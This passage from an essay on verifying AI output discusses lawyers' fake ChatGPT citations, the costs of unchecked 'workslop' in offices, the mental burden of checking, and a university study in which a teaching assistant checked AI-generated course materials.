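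An organisation can also be responsible for what its chatbot tells the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues report that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The airline therefore couldn't rely on customers to check the chatbot's answer against the rest of the site.

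### Why lawyers skip a check that takes minutes

*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that lets anyone find the case a citation refers to. Developers can use a related service to check every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million citations.

The fines alone may be too small to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations that take three minutes each to look up, and the lawyer values an hour at $300. If the only risk were a $3,000 fine, checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of a fine exceeded 10%. But a lawyer may also lose clients or be unable to practise for months. If the total loss were $100,000, checking would be worthwhile once the chance exceeded 0.3%.

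Lawyers who don't check AI output may underestimate the risk. Information Matters suggests that people who skip verification may think an error, or getting caught, is unlikely, and compares this with speeding. Getting away with it many times can make the risk seem smaller than it is.

Users also find reasons to accept risks they know about. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate student researchers. When a model failed, the students took precautions such as checking its output. They then justified the remaining risk, for example by pointing to the time they saved, until a model failed again.

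Time pressure can stop people from checking even when they intend to. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) studied hackathons, events where people build software against a deadline. Some participants who normally checked AI output said they couldn't always do so, and checking seemed to be among the steps most likely to be cut. Others didn't know enough about the subject to judge the output. Neither study involved lawyers, but lawyers also work to deadlines.

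Access was also a problem in *Mata*, where the lawyers said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. The copies of cases they got from ChatGPT may have looked like confirmation, but ChatGPT had also produced the fake citations.

### Polished work that colleagues have to repair

Offices usually have no judge or opposing lawyer looking for mistakes, so the next person to use a document may have to find them. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. It could be a long report that never answers the question or a set of slides that someone else has to rewrite.

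The figures come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, ran it with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of workers had received workslop in the previous month, and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents estimated 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop. About 40% of it came from colleagues at the same level, and 18% went from staff to their managers.

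BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The two figures fit together if only the 40% who receive workslop cost $186 a month:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.40 \times \$186 \times 12 \approx \$8.9 \text{ million}$$

The $9 million is therefore extrapolated from what workers remembered, not a loss found in a company's accounts. Workers also had to judge for themselves whether something was AI-generated, and bad documents existed before AI. BetterUp has an interest in a high figure because its infographic on the survey presents its coaching platform as the remedy.

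The same problem came up in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Microsoft and two universities. They asked 1,534 Microsoft employees what qualities they wanted in human colleagues or in AI, and 187 said in their answers that AI had moved work onto whoever received the output. The survey doesn't show how much work it moved, but Microsoft sells AI tools and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

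Choudhuri and colleagues also cite research suggesting that recipients may not know what to check because senders don't always say they used AI. Senders who do say so may seem less trustworthy or less competent.

### Estimates of checking time

Other estimates of time spent on poor AI output vary widely. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of US desk workers in which 38% had received workslop. Those workers estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it, or about 2% of a 160-hour working month. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (Gaetano, 2026) reports an estimate from the accounting software company Sage that verifying and correcting AI output takes perhaps 15 hours a week or more. Fifteen hours is about 38% of a 40-hour week.

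The two figures measure different things, since the first covers other people's output and the second may include a person's own. Both also depend on people's estimates of their time. In METR's first trial, programmers' estimates of how much time AI had saved them were off by about 40 percentage points, and workers may be no better at estimating how long they spend checking. Screen recordings from the trial showed that programmers spent 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. This figure was measured, but it covers only a few programmers using early-2025 tools.

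Several other surveys come from companies or websites with something to promote. TechRadar's *The verification economy is redefining productivity* warns that checking AI output is a growing burden, but its author is a marketing executive at the document software company Foxit and relies on Foxit's own research. Founder Reports' *How AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager’s Workload* found that managers were more likely than other staff to redo work that relied too heavily on AI. Managers already review more of other people's work, so the finding doesn't show that AI increased their share of this rework.

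Logging what people do would give better evidence than asking them. Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026), in *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, designed an experiment in which participants work on a literature review containing fabricated citations and misleading conclusions. The researchers vary the time pressure and participants' ability to verify the material, and software records whether they check it.

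### Knowing what to check and when to stop

Even accurate timings wouldn't show how difficult the checking was. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, Feigh (2026), a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes this difficulty from the viewpoint of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental effort that people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and suitable, and links the term to a paper from ICIS 2026, an information-systems conference.

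People usually know when their own writing is good enough. Someone checking an AI draft doesn't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like, so it is hard to know when to stop. Finding an error doesn't end the work, because the checker has to correct it and then check the correction. If there is no error, an hour of careful checking may produce no visible result. Feigh argues that this makes checking feel unproductive and that people may gradually become less vigilant when a system is usually right.

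Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced much better than what they had only read. Someone who writes a report may therefore remember which figure was a guess, while someone reading an AI draft has no such memory to help them decide what to check.

In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one engineer said AI had made the work harder, partly because being accountable for the output meant reading it line by line. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) adds that checking can take a long time even when the output turns out to be sound, and that the output's length is a poor guide to the effort needed. A short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

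Feigh is more convincing on why checking is hard than on the timed studies. Feigh writes that programmers took longer when their work included a verification step, but METR's trial had no separate verification step.

Checking for fake citations avoids most of the difficulties Feigh describes, because a lawyer can list every citation, look each one up and stop at the end of the list. Other legal mistakes are harder to check for. The first two columns of this table come from Hicks, and the third is based on Feigh's question of when to stop checking.

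| Mistake | What catches it | When the checker can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Citation of a case that doesn't exist | Looking up the citation | After the last citation |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully | After comparing every case with the claim it supports |
| Case that a court has overturned | A database that tracks later decisions | After the last case |
| Argument that hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No clear point |

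If better models mainly remove fake citations, lawyers will have fewer errors to find, but a larger share of the remaining errors will take careful reading or expert judgement to catch. Most office documents are closer to the last row, because nobody can list in advance everything that might be wrong with, for example, a strategy report.

### Who should check

When several people use the same document, checking it once before sharing it usually saves time. If a report goes to ten colleagues and a check takes 15 minutes, the sender can spend 15 minutes or the recipients can spend 150 between them. The sender may also know where the figures came from. But if the sender can't judge the content, someone else has to check it.

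Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied this arrangement in a first-year economics course at a UK university. In 2024/25, the lecturer for the second half of the course used Google's NotebookLM to turn slides and readings into podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides with quizzes. A graduate teaching assistant checked everything against the course documents and revised or regenerated parts that were vague or didn't fit the course. Students then received the materials labelled as AI-generated and academically verified.

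Dang and Nguyen compared 85 students from that year with 85 from the year before, who had no such materials. Students weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Dang and Nguyen used the first half of the course, which had no AI materials in either year, to estimate how marks would have changed without the materials.

| Average exam mark out of 50 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
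| First half, no AI materials in either year | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Second half, AI materials in 2024/25 | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

If marks in the second half had fallen as they did in the first, the average would have been 32.51. The actual average was 2.34 marks higher. About three quarters of this difference came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students, and there was almost no effect among the top three fifths. But without the five lowest scorers from the earlier year, the difference falls to 1.56 marks and could be due to chance.

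The result for marks below 30, the boundary for an upper-second-class grade, is more robust. The number of these marks fell from 20 to 9 in the second half of the course and rose from 6 to 16 in the first half, which had no AI materials. Dang and Nguyen combine the two changes into an effect of 24.7 percentage points, or 21 students. Nearly half of that effect comes from the worse results in the first half.

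Students may therefore have moved revision time to the half with the new podcasts and quizzes, which would raise marks there and lower them in the other half. Dang and Nguyen checked whether students' marks in the two halves had become less closely related, as they should have if students had neglected one half for the other. The correlation instead rose from 0.28 to 0.48, but that rise could be due to chance, so this explanation remains possible.

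The study also can't show how much the checking contributed, because no group received the same materials unchecked. Quizzes and podcasts might have helped weaker students even with a few errors in them. Dang and Nguyen suggest comparing checked and unchecked versions.

In the study, one assistant estimated spending about 30 minutes a week producing and checking the materials, mostly on checking, or 2.5 hours over five weeks. That is 1.8 minutes for each of the 85 students, and it would be half a minute each in a course with 300. If every student had spent 2.5 hours on the same check, it would have taken more than 212 hours in total, and many of them wouldn't have known enough to do it well.

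When one check serves many readers, smaller errors also become worth looking for. Suppose, in Lijo's formula, that finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten. If the error would waste ten minutes of a single reader's time, looking for it never saves time. If it would waste ten minutes for each of 85 readers, checking saves time on average once the chance of an error exceeds 0.6%. At a 10% chance, the best length for the check is 14 minutes, or about 10 seconds per reader.

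The drawback is that an error the expert misses reaches everyone. Dang and Nguyen also collected comments from 36 students. One said she had listened for mistakes until she learned of the check, then relaxed. Another said the label made him more critical. Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can still reassure students after the checking has become careless, and they recommend recording how long each check took and what it changed.

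Readers can still catch some errors the expert misses. If each of 85 students had a 5% chance of noticing an error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would notice it would be $1 - 0.95^{85}$, or about 99%. But a student who noticed it would have to report it, and the course team would have to correct it for everyone else.
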